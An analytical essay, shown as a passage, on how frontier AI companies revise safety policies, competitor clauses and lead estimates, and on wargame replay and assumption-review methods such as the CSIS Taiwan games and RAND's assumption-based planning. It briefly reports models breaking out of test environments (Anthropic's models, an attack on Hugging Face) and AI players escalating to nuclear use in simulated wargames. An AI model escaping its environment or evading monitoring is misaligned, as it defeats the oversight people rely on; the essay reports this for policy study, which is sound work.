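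Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that in November Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to better protect its weights and align the model with its developers' intentions. The company also began requiring its most sensitive models to run on computers with tightly restricted access. Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that Dario Amodei said no actual or suspected incident at the company had led to the slowdown. The break-ins by its own models that Anthropic had disclosed that summer may still have influenced the decision, but the company's stated reason was caution about what came next.

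### What the policies assume about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic also have competitor clauses, which make a company's duties depend on what other developers do. OpenAI introduced one in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. OpenAI announced the revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it emphasised that safety would depend more on real-world safeguards as models became more capable.

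The condition about overall risk leaves a lot of room for judgement, even though it looks strict. Once a rival's dangerous model is available, one more may add little risk, because anyone who wants to misuse such a model already can. The same reasoning would apply to a third developer and a fourth. But OpenAI can invoke the clause only after a release that everyone can see, not on the basis of a rumour about what a rival is building.

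Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it dropped this commitment, arguing that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic conceded that this scenario had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for, which makes the scenario a planning assumption about rivals' intent.

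The new duties apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018–2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a "significant lead". It must also delay if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. Neither duty applies if both kinds of evidence about competitors are missing.

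That last situation may be the most common, because clear evidence about every rival is very hard to get. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company at or near the frontier. Anthropic might therefore have five rivals to check. Suppose it is 90% sure of each that it will not soon have a highly capable model. If these judgements are independent, the probability that none of them will is only

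$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

To be 90% sure about all five rivals, Anthropic would have to be about 98% sure about each one, but rivals often keep their best models private for months. In practice, the policy treats a rival as close behind unless Anthropic can show otherwise. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree about how much this changed. An Anthropic employee who took significant responsibility for the change pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A reader replied in a comment that moving from an unconditional commitment to a conditional one was a massive change. The reader has the better argument, because a company has to publish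 and defend new text to amend a policy, whereas a condition can release it from a duty without any amendment.

The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, went further and accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on, though he gave it credit for admitting this in advance. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, mentions a reason for the change besides competition, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Declaring it could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed one such threshold, for automating AI research.

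Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them too, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. This is an argument for common standards, but it could also become an excuse to wait for other companies to act.

### How far behind are the rivals?

The best-known test of the assumed American lead came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that in some respects came close to the best American ones at lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei called many claims about the threat to American leadership greatly overstated and argued that the release made controls on chip exports to China even more important. In the ChinaTalk interview, he said Anthropic had for over a year regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese developer.

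Amodei publicly revised one belief when he added DeepSeek, a Chinese company, to his count of near-frontier developers, but his conclusion in favor of export controls became stronger. This is consistent, because a small lead may need more protection than a large one. But if DeepSeek had been far behind, supporters of export controls could have said that the controls were working. If both outcomes support the same policy, the argument for it does not depend on the size of the lead.

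Later estimates of the lag vary, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the best ones by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. According to Dima's account of the November announcement, Anthropic estimated that the leading Chinese developers were six to 12 months behind it, while the leading American developers were often only a few months apart. In a paper about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic described a substantial lead in computing power but a much smaller one in model intelligence, where it called Chinese labs "not far behind".

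By a rough calculation from these figures, Anthropic could delay for six weeks, or about 1.4 months, and stay ahead of Chinese developers. If its lead is six to 12 months and they keep working at their usual speed, 4.6 to 10.6 months would remain. Even a four-month lead would shrink only to 2.6 months. Amodei has also proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Two such waits a year would take four to six months, which could use up a four-month lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because companies could do other research in the meantime.

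Leads measured in months are also hard to compare over time when progress is speeding up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found the company developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If its rivals have sped up as much, a six-month lead now represents as much progress as a 12-month lead did then, so a company's lead in months could halve without its rivals getting any closer in capability.

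The November delay is the best evidence so far of how the competitor clause affects Anthropic's behaviour. American rivals were only a few months away, so Anthropic probably could not have shown that it had a significant lead, and the clause probably didn't require it to slow down. It still delayed for six weeks, having clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The clause therefore sets a minimum, and people who feared that Anthropic would never slow down without a clear lead were too pessimistic, at least about a delay of this length.

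In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still argues that halting or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei supposes, especially when judged by whether China could push the frontier forward by itself. A Chinese developer that catches up by learning from American models might slow down if those models stopped improving. Estimates of the lag can't settle whether it would, because they measure how far behind the followers are while the leaders keep advancing.

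### What prompted the revisions

The table lists the main changes. The delay is the time from the evidence to the revision or, where the evidence gives no clear starting point, from the first wording to the revision.

| Assumption | First wording | Later evidence | Revision | Delay | Public link to an exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which insiders Anthropic's security must stop | Before May 2025: all but highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | None cited; Anthropic reconsidered the threat | May 2025: sophisticated insiders excluded; February 2026: industry advised to guard against insiders for the strongest systems | Nine months between the revisions | None; Anthropic planned simulated insider attacks in October 2024 |
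| Who might steal a model from Google DeepMind | Before April 2026: a lower bar for misuse risks | None established | April 2026: measures added against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | Seven months after the previous version | None |
| A self-replicating model needs stricter safeguards (Anthropic) | September 2023 | A better understanding of the threat, according to Anthropic | October 2024: reduced to a checkpoint | 13 months | None |
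| Models stay inside test environments (OpenAI) | Unwritten; inferred from practice | July 2026: attack on Hugging Face | August 2026: rewrite announced, monitoring required | 29 days | None |
| Anthropic can keep its commitments whatever rivals do | September 2023 | January 2025: DeepSeek's release, though Anthropic cites a collective action problem | February 2026: duty to delay tied to a significant lead | 13 months after DeepSeek | None |
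| A rival may release a high-risk model without safeguards (OpenAI) | April 2025 | No public use of the clause | Rewrite of the framework announced in August 2026 | Not applicable | None |

Only Google DeepMind's revisions look as if they might follow a schedule. It published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) 230 days after version 2.0, and version 3.1 followed 207 days later. With so few versions, the regularity could be a coincidence. Anthropic's intervals between versions range from 27 days to more than a year, so a fixed timetable does not explain them.

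Anthropic seems to have revised its policy mostly because of its experience running it. In announcing version 3.0, it wrote that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years. Several smaller changes corrected definitions or altered who reviews its reports. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for changing its commitments about pausing, but it did not claim that a particular rival had done anything new. OpenAI's rewrite was the revision most clearly prompted by an incident, and it was by far the fastest response in the table.

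This fits the prediction that AI companies' plans follow competitors and public incidents more closely than they follow exercises, but the support is weak because most exercises are private.

None of these cases passes the test for lock-in caused by an exercise, because there is no evidence that an exercise supplied or strengthened any of the assumptions. Most would also fail other parts of the test. OpenAI started revising its framework within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic may have had evidence of its own models' break-ins in its records before anyone recognised it, but its planners could not have ignored evidence they hadn't noticed. Anthropic narrowed its standard on insiders based on an argument, and no publicly known theft has since shown that argument to be wrong.

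The assumption about rivals is the one most likely to become fixed later. A policy that commits a company to delay while it has a significant lead depends on an estimate of that lead, and Anthropic must analyse the competition in its regular risk reports if it relies on rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead. But it has not published a figure for what counts as "significant". If its rivals turned out to be 12 months behind, Anthropic could still decide that this lead was too short to make a pause safe, and outsiders could not point to any published wording that ruled out that decision.

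## Ways to design an exercise so that its assumptions stay open

If a company can't find out how far behind its rivals are, it still has to use some figure in its exercises. Whether people come to treat that figure as a fact depends partly on who plays Red, who makes the rulings, and whether the company ever runs the exercise with a different figure. Most advice on these points comes from people who run wargames and rests on their experience more than on experiments.

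### Who plays and who makes the rulings

Seventeen wargamers met in October 2017 to discuss why some games help the US Defense Department and others mislead it. According to *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), about half of them worked out how they would rig a game. They would let the sponsor lead Blue, put advocates of the sponsor's idea among the umpires, misstate what weapons can do, and hide the calculations in a simulation that nobody can inspect. Much of the group's advice is to do the opposite.

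The group insisted that Blue must be able to lose, so Red needs the freedom to depart from the adversary's doctrine. The best evidence for this is still the navy's 1933 game, in which the Japanese side could ruin the American plan. Red also needs to know what Blue can do. The group complained that Blue sometimes receives new capabilities without Red's knowledge, so Red cannot look for a counter.

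A game's sponsor often owns the plan being tested. Downes-Martin and colleagues suggest having sponsors play Red and keeping them out of Blue and the rulings. A head of security who has to steal the company's own model in the game knows better than most people where the company's defences are weak. But a sponsor who wants the plan to succeed could hold back when playing Red. The group also suggested placing an outside observer on each team, which would make this harder to hide.

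An independent board could review the scenario and the game database before play and have the power to reject assumptions. It would help most by checking the figures for Red, the adversary side, because players are less able to question those than the figures for their own side. The review works less well if the reviewers come from the same small field as the designers and share their beliefs.

The group did not compare games that followed its advice with games that ignored it, and it expected some people to object to the cost. One of its recommendations also works against the others. The group wanted a game's design to fit the sponsors' preconceptions as closely as possible without being driven by them, so that sponsors would be more willing to accept the results. This is hard to do, because if a chief executive believes that a rival is nine months behind, a game that assumes a nine-month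 gap will feel credible and leave the belief untested.

### More than one adversary

A designer can keep an assumption open by running the sponsor's version of the exercise and then versions that vary the assumption. Suppose a company's security upgrade takes 12 months, and the company plays the same game against a rival that catches up in 3, 9 or 18 months. The upgrade comes too late at 3 and 9 months and in time at 18. In the after-action report, the designer can then tell planners that the upgrade fails if a rival catches up within about a year. Planners would then know which estimate matters and how wrong it would have to be before the plan should change.

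Different versions of an exercise may still share too many assumptions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran two tabletop exercises about nuclear escalation by China. In one, China used nuclear weapons on a limited scale while it held a slight military advantage (CNAS, 2024). Participants in both exercises saw nuclear strikes on American allies as turning points. But both exercises also assumed that China would use limited nuclear escalation to end the war on favorable terms, so their agreement is not evidence about what would happen if China avoided nuclear weapons altogether.

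Replay can test Blue's ideas too. In *Five Wargames Every Force Design Process Needs*, Ambler, Nix and Reese (2026) recommend playing a future problem twice with the same forces, once with existing methods and once with the proposed new method. These two games are part of a longer sequence in which planners first check whether there is a problem at all and consider specific equipment only at the end. Planners could then trace a mistake to its source before it became part of a requirement. CISA, by contrast, began its playbook before its first exercise.

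The sequence is a proposal, and Ambler and colleagues do not report a trial of it. They give a good historical reason for caution about requirements drawn from games. In 1935 Rear Admiral Ernest King, who ran the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, observed that the wargame rules for aircraft reflected opinion as much as experience, because naval aviation had not yet fought a war.

### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

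The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, has published a detailed example of replay. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) describe a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, which they ran 24 times. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most runs lasted about six turns. Written rules based on past battles and weapons data determined combat results, so an umpire couldn't bring back sunk ships at will.

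The team identified 25 uncertain assumptions, chose the most likely value for each, and used all of these values in three runs. China lost quickly in two of them and was heading for defeat in the third. The other 21 runs changed one or more assumptions. The table lists some of the changes, along with assumptions the team never varied.

| Assumption | Usual value | Alternative | Effect of the change |
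|---|---|---|---|
| American intervention | Immediate | None | Very large, favours China |
| American use of bases in Japan | Allowed | Refused | Very large, favours China |
| Start of American combat | Immediate | 14 days late | Significant, favours China |
| JASSM-ER missile against ships | Works | Does not work | Significant, favours China |
| Taiwanese army's reaction | Immediate | Paralysed for four days | Significant, favours China |
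| Both sides' ship defences | Work well | Work poorly | Large, favours Taiwan |
| Quality of the newest fighters | Equal | American ones better | Little |
| China's choice of strategy | Invasion | Never varied | Unknown |
| Taiwan's will to resist | Strong | Never varied | Unknown |
| Cyber and anti-satellite weapons | Moderately effective | Never varied | Unknown |

The replays showed which assumptions were worth arguing about. The relative quality of American and Chinese fighters hardly affected the outcome, because about 90% of the aircraft that the United States and its partners lost were on the ground. Whether the aircraft could use Japanese bases mattered far more. The United States lost two aircraft carriers in each of the three standard runs, but assuming poorer ship defences still helped Taiwan, because that assumption applied to both sides and China had far more ships exposed to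 missiles.

Repeated play also reduced the influence of any one player's choices. In one run, the Chinese player tried to defend China's coast while invading Taiwan and lost the whole invasion fleet in a single turn. Other players found much better strategies, but someone who had seen only that game would have thought an invasion hopeless. The designers tended to settle on a few approaches they considered best. Outside players brought new ideas, most of which failed, though some improved on the designers' own.

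Cancian and colleagues write that changing the assumptions one by one would have taken more than 33.5 million games. That is actually the number of possible combinations if each assumption has two values:

$$2^{25} = 33{,}554{,}432.$$

Changing one assumption at a time takes 25 games, plus one with the usual values. That makes 26, only two more than the team played. Changing every possible pair would take another

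$$\frac{25 \times 24}{2} = 300.$$

Pairs are worth testing because assumptions can interact, and the team did find two that had more effect together than separately.

In most of the 21 runs, the team changed several assumptions at once, so it is harder to tell which ones mattered. In the runs that Cancian and colleagues describe, for example, Japan refuses the use of its bases only when American bombers, or all American forces, are also absent. Even a single change is hard to judge from so few games. It is uncertain whether the JASSM-ER, a long-range missile, can hit ships. When the team assumed that it couldn't and changed nothing else, China lost decisively in one run out of three, compared with two out of three when it could, but luck could easily explain that difference.

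Events in the games are better evidence for the missile's importance. In every standard run, the United States fired its entire stock of about 450 specialised anti-ship missiles within a week, so it needed another weapon to keep up the attack. Cancian and colleagues present their scorecard as judgements informed by play and do not claim statistical significance.

### Printing the assumptions beside the results

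Because the team published its assumptions, a reader can reject one and work out what follows. Take ship defences. The team gave each interceptor a 70% chance of stopping an incoming missile, and ships fired two at each fast missile. The chance that at least one would work was

$$1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91.$$

After the team allowed for other defences and malfunctions, only 7.4% of supersonic missiles hit their targets. In a historical count by B. R. Prakash, which the team cites, 34 of 124 missiles (27%) hit ships that were alert and defended themselves. The standard runs therefore assumed much better defences than the historical record suggests. Cancian and colleagues themselves call the 70% figure optimistic, and in their alternative a quarter of missiles got through.

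Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Cancian and colleagues give the number of runs with assumptions favourable to China as 19 in one place and 18 in another. Neither figure fits, because the three standard runs, two that favoured Taiwan, one in which Taiwan fought alone and at least one extreme scenario leave room for no more than 17. They also write that the same rules applied throughout, but elsewhere they mention slight changes that players suggested, such as adding American submarines in the Philippine Sea. These slips don't overturn the main finding, but they matter to anyone counting outcomes.

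Readers still have to look at the assumptions. Downes-Martin and colleagues observed that stakeholders rarely read a full game report and prefer the quick briefing right after the game. A company that wants executives to remember where the "nine months" figure came from should explain it in that briefing.

### What all 24 games had in common

In every run, China invaded and Taiwan resisted. Fixing Taiwan's resistance was practical, because an immediate surrender would leave no battle to play. But the main finding that an invasion would probably fail depends on Taiwanese morale, which Cancian and colleagues admit is hard to predict. China might also choose a different strategy. The 26 later games in CSIS's *Lights Out?* replaced the invasion with a blockade, which CSIS concluded would be neither cheap nor safe for Beijing and could lead to a large war.

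The invasion games also left out decisions about escalation. A later report on games that included nuclear weapons, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024), suggests this was a serious omission. Players used nuclear weapons in eight cases, and in seven of them a Chinese team used them first because it was facing defeat on Taiwan. A Chinese defeat, the most likely outcome according to the 2023 games, is therefore also the outcome that a nuclear attack would be most likely to change.

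### AI systems as Red

Replaying an exercise with human players is slow and expensive. League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, argue that AI players could complete hundreds of runs in hours, while people might complete dozens over several months. That speed would make it realistic to test 300 pairs of assumptions. But using AI players adds assumptions from their training text and instructions.

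In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had AI models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other side's choice. They picked their actions from a menu of 30, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

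According to League and Dawson, Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, which would be 20 of the 21. Payne reports that strategic nuclear attacks were rare, but that no model accommodated its opponent or withdrew.

Some of this escalation came from the design. To represent accidents, the rules occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, but never a milder one, and one of the two countries had a leader with a high tolerance for risk. Deadlines strongly affected which model won. Against the other models, Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and most of those with one. A planner who had tried only one kind of game would have been wrong about which model was the tougher opponent in the other kind.

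League and Dawson got a very different result from their own AI players. Red and Blue were nuclear powers with an old border dispute. In the first case, the two sides staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided escalation. In the third, League and Dawson gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

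This led League and Dawson to suggest that AI players escalate because of a game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had instead blamed training data that contains far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson caution that three cases with a few runs each can't settle the matter. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since their players began without set goals and could write any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu, as Payne's did. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

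More runs of the same three cases wouldn't tell them. If every run had a 95% chance of nuclear use, the probability of getting through even two runs without it would be

$$0.05^2 = 0.0025,$$

or one in 400. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between their first two cases and Payne's games. To separate the effect of goals from the effect of the menu, they would need four versions of one game, covering each combination of goal or no goal with menu or free choice.

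If the result holds up, an assumption about Red's intent mattered more than one about its weapons. But in the AI Futures Project's exercise, China's shortage of chips seemed to matter more than its goals.

Repetition can't remove a bias that every copy of a model shares. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes the hundredth weighing as wrong as the first. They recommend comparing models from different companies and with different instructions, and checking them against something outside the models.

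In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a game to test whether people would find an AI adversary credible. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game, in which 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers faced ChatGPT in the role of Russia. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, under naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The game's five turns covered about a day.

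Participants and outside Russia specialists found much of the AI's play realistic. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coastguard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage of the boarding. Such responses divided the attachés over whether to press on or hold back. But the specialists thought the AI was more rational than the Kremlin. It never made a direct nuclear threat, and it once proposed a conference on the Arctic environment. Wolfe attributes this restraint partly to the instructions, which penalised escalation, and partly to training text that makes models tend to give reasoned, consensus-style answers.

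Training text has thus been offered as a partial explanation for both too much aggression in Payne's games and too much caution in Wolfe's. It could explain both, but the designs also differed in ways that would produce the same contrast. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average. If the chance of nuclear use were the same in every turn (a simplification), a rate of 95% per game would mean about 17% per turn. A five-turn game would then have only about a 62% chance of nuclear use, even with the same players and no penalty for escalation.

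An adversary can seem credible without being accurate. The attachés and specialists judged the AI by whether it behaved like the Russia they knew, so they might have rated it lower for a clever move that Russia had never tried. Wolfe recommends giving the AI a profile of the leader's temperament and risk tolerance. The profile might make the AI more realistic, but it would also build one theory of Vladimir Putin into every replay.

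### Assumptions that nobody thought to vary

Replaying an exercise tests only the assumptions that someone thought to vary, however easy replay becomes. The CSIS team added to its list of assumptions as it played. It realised how much depended on the JASSM-ER missile only after several runs, then checked the published evidence and found that nobody could be sure the missile would hit ships. Outside players raised other possibilities that the designers had missed.

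China kept failing to win outright against American forces, so the team also asked what would have to be true for China to succeed, and built an extreme scenario called Ragnarok around the answer. In that scenario, Japan stayed neutral, American bombers could not take part, and China won. An AI company could likewise start with a disaster, such as a model theft that nobody notices for a year, and ask what would have made it possible.

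The people answering will still name only causes they can imagine, which is also why the Naval War College's games left out the Type 93 torpedo.

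## Ways to keep a plan's assumptions under review

An exercise tests a plan for a few days, but the plan may stay in force for years. Somebody has to notice when one of its assumptions fails. It helps if they have decided beforehand what would count as failure and how they would respond.

### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed a method for reviewing a plan's assumptions around the end of the Cold War. The US Army had been planning its doctrine up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends, which are a poor guide to a very uncertain future. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposes five steps that start from an organisation's existing plan.

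The first step is to find the assumptions whose failure would force significant changes in the plan. These aren't always the ones people care about most. The Army, for example, spent heavily on preparing to fight alongside allies, but having to fight alone would not have forced it to give up its doctrine, while the failure of its long-range weapons would have.

Many such assumptions are unwritten. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for statements about what the organisation will do, then asking what would have to be true of the world for each to be the right choice. A reviewer could ask this about an instruction such as "Security upgrades run on a nine-month cycle" to find the forecast about a rival that it depends on. When the RAND team discussed a draft of the Army's doctrine with its writers, the two groups agreed on 23 assumptions, eight of them implicit.

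The method works poorly on a plan that avoids hard choices. RAND tried it on an Army list of modernisation projects ranked without regard to cost, and learned little because the list covered almost anything that might happen. A reviewer would learn equally little from an AI company's promise to guard against every attacker.

Next, planners judge which assumptions could fail within the plan's lifetime. To keep experts from just extending current trends, RAND asked 16 of them to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army's job had become. The questions showed which changes the experts thought might matter. Fourteen experts completed all three rounds. The researchers then matched four of the Army's assumptions with changes that could overturn them.

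The third step is to name signposts, which should be hard to misread and hard to fake. Participants in an Army workshop found clear signposts for weapons, such as a demonstration of technology that could defeat American precision weapons. But they couldn't find a single event that would show the Army was losing its main role in keeping the world stable. The United Nations sending troops to a conflict would be one sign, but it might do that several times without replacing the United States.

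The last two steps are to choose shaping actions and hedging actions. Shaping actions are meant to control whether an assumption fails. For example, the Army could pay for research to keep its long-range weapons effective. Hedging actions prepare the organisation for failure. To find them, planners describe a world in which the assumption has already failed, plan for that world, and work out what they would need to have done beforehand.

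Considering every combination of failed assumptions takes so much work that Dewar and colleagues recommend treating each failure separately. Ten assumptions that could each fail in one way have $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ combinations of failures. Treating them separately can miss something important, though, since a rival catching up and an employee stealing a model might do much more damage together than separately.

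Planners also have to decide whether to act now or wait for a signpost. They can wait if the signpost would appear early enough for the action to take effect, or if they could act quickly after the assumption failed. Otherwise they should consider acting now.

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell benefited from questioning its assumptions about oil prices. Prices had been high for nearly ten years when Shell's planners considered how they might collapse. The company therefore avoided buying other oil companies at premium prices, and when oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half of what they had cost six months earlier. Dewar and colleagues take this account from a book by Peter Schwartz. The account doesn't include how much Shell spent preparing for events that never happened.

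Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Even following one plan for years wouldn't prove it without a competing plan for comparison. They propose judging the method by whether planners find it useful, and they call it a success by that standard, though planners may also find a method useful because it reassures them.

### Reviewing military plans

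Joint Publication 5-0 is the US armed forces' planning manual. According to NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the National Defense University, a major revision of the manual turned plans for possible wars into branches of the campaign plans that guide a command's everyday activity. The everyday campaign should address the war plan's assumptions to reduce uncertainty. For example, if a war plan assumes that an ally will open its airfields, the command can use peacetime talks to find out whether the ally would agree and to make agreement more likely.

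An article in Military Strategy Magazine advises planners to re-examine assumptions constantly and to develop branch plans for the failures that would do the most damage. A signpost, meaning an event that shows an assumption is failing, is of little use unless someone has prepared a response to it. In Iraq in 2003, the collapse of the government was a very clear signpost, but American decision-makers didn't react promptly and had no fallback plan.

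The Joint Chiefs of Staff also have a formal process for scheduling and reviewing plans. A plan that may be in force for years needs both scheduled reviews and signposts. A scheduled review makes someone look at the plan even when nothing seems wrong, and they may notice a problem that nobody foresaw, but an assumption can fail the week after the review. A signpost can prompt a review as soon as the evidence arrives, but only for failures that somebody thought of in advance.

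### Techniques for challenging an assumption

Intelligence agencies and businesses use several quicker techniques. In one, the key assumptions check, analysts list the assumptions behind their argument and ask why they believe each one and what would make it false. This resembles the first two steps of RAND's method.

In a premortem, the people responsible for a plan imagine that it has already failed, and each writes down why. Its main use is to find reasons for failure that nobody had mentioned. Imagining an outcome also tends to make it seem likelier, so a premortem may partly offset the months planners have usually spent imagining success. But it is a poor way to estimate the chance of failure, because people may overrate the failures they have just imagined.

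With an independent red team, people who did not write the plan review its assumptions. Dewar and colleagues at RAND found that identifying an organisation's assumptions required close knowledge of it, but thought outsiders might be better at imagining changes that could overturn those assumptions. An AI company could have its own staff list the assumptions and then ask outsiders how each might fail.

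Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a more elaborate method in which an analyst lists the plausible explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop people from collecting only evidence that supports the explanation they already prefer.

ACH can mislead when one explanation starts out much likelier than the others. Suppose a company finds that a large file left its network at night for a foreign server. Either a spy took it or an employee made a mistake. If an analyst decides that both details count against a mistake and neither counts against a spy, ACH points to the spy. But suppose 98% of such transfers in the past were mistakes, and each detail is three times likelier if a spy was responsible. The odds of a spy were 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. If the details are independent, they multiply those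 odds by nine:

$$\frac{1}{49} \times 9 = \frac{9}{49}, \qquad p = \frac{9}{9+49} \approx 0.16.$$

A mistake is still a much more likely explanation. Critics also object that ACH discourages analysts from considering how pieces of evidence are related. If an employee was working from another time zone, the late hour and the foreign server have the same cause and should count as one clue.

### Tests of ACH

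The few rigorous tests of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) are discouraging. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared two groups of intelligence analysts from the same cohort, one that had recently learned ACH and used it, and one with no training in it. The ACH group gave slightly less accurate probabilities. They also broke the rules of probability more, for example by giving alternatives probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, or the effect of the order in which evidence arrived.

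A small study that finds no benefit is weak evidence that none exists. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts. With 25 people in each of two groups, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a benefit so large that the average ACH user outperforms 79% of people not using it. It would usually miss a modest improvement. Tests can also be unrealistic. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that earlier evaluations used numerical evidence that participants could assume was perfectly accurate, which real intelligence seldom is.

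A technique's popularity is weak evidence that it works. The US government's 2009 *Tradecraft Primer* recommends analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and a 2013 handbook from the UK Ministry of Defence features it prominently. Dhami and colleagues find this popularity surprising because researchers have tested ACH so little. Chang and Tetlock (2016) warn that such techniques could turn analysts' overconfidence into underconfidence.

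Asking several people for their probabilities and combining the answers may work better. Karvetski and colleagues (2013) found that averaging people's judgements improved accuracy, and that weighting some people more than others improved it further. A company could do this in an afternoon with its estimates of a rival's progress.

### A register entry for a six-month lead

These techniques help little if planners decide what a measurement means only after seeing it. MITRE's *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* reports an experiment, with a more realistic task than most, in which people's current beliefs significantly affected how they assessed new evidence. A register of assumptions can reduce this problem by having planners agree in advance how they will respond.

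Suppose an AI company spends five months testing each new model before release. It thinks it has time for this because it leads every rival by at least six months. Its register might contain this entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The company leads every rival by at least six months |
| What depends on it | Five months of safety testing before each release |
| Source | Analysts' comparison of published test results, 10 January 2027 |
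| Confidence | 80% |
| Owner | Head of forecasting, who has no responsibility for release dates |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027, unless the owner renews it with new evidence |
| Signpost | A new estimate of the lead every three months, always by the same method |
| Threshold | More than a 30% chance that the assumption is false |
| Action when crossed | Within a month, prepare a schedule that runs the most important tests first, and have the board decide whether to finish testing if a rival releases first |

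The source and dated confidence would give outsiders the record they now lack for telling whether an exercise has strengthened an assumption. If confidence rose from 80% to 95% after a game that scripted the rival's progress, anyone who read the register could ask why. Unlike a higher headquarters' assumptions under US joint doctrine, this one would lapse on its expiry date unless somebody produced evidence for it.

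The threshold depends on two costs. Suppose preparing the new schedule costs 3 units, and being overtaken without one costs 10. If preparing prevents that loss, it is worthwhile when the chance that the assumption is false exceeds $3/10$, or 30%. The chance is 20% at the start, so the company keeps its plan.

In April the new estimate puts the lead at four months. This doesn't prove the assumption false, because the method makes errors. Suppose it gives a reading of four months or less 10% of the time when the lead is really six months or more, and 50% of the time when the lead is shorter. Such a reading is then five times likelier if the assumption is false. The odds that it is false were 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, so

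$$\frac{1}{4} \times 5 = \frac{5}{4}, \qquad p = \frac{5}{5+4} \approx 0.56.$$

That is well above the threshold, so the action is due by May. Without the register, a manager who disliked the result could look for another measure that gave a better result. The manager would probably find one, because published estimates of the lag between developers range from about four months to a year.

The company may also need to measure its lead more often. If the lead shrinks just after a reading, the company won't find out until the next one three months later, and it will need another month to prepare the new schedule. A four-month lead would be gone by then. Monthly readings would cut the delay to two months.

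### False alarms and moving thresholds

More frequent readings also produce more false alarms. If the lead really is six months or more and errors are independent, the probability of at least one reading of four months or less in a year is

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34 \quad \text{with quarterly readings,} \qquad 1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 0.72 \quad \text{with monthly ones.}$$

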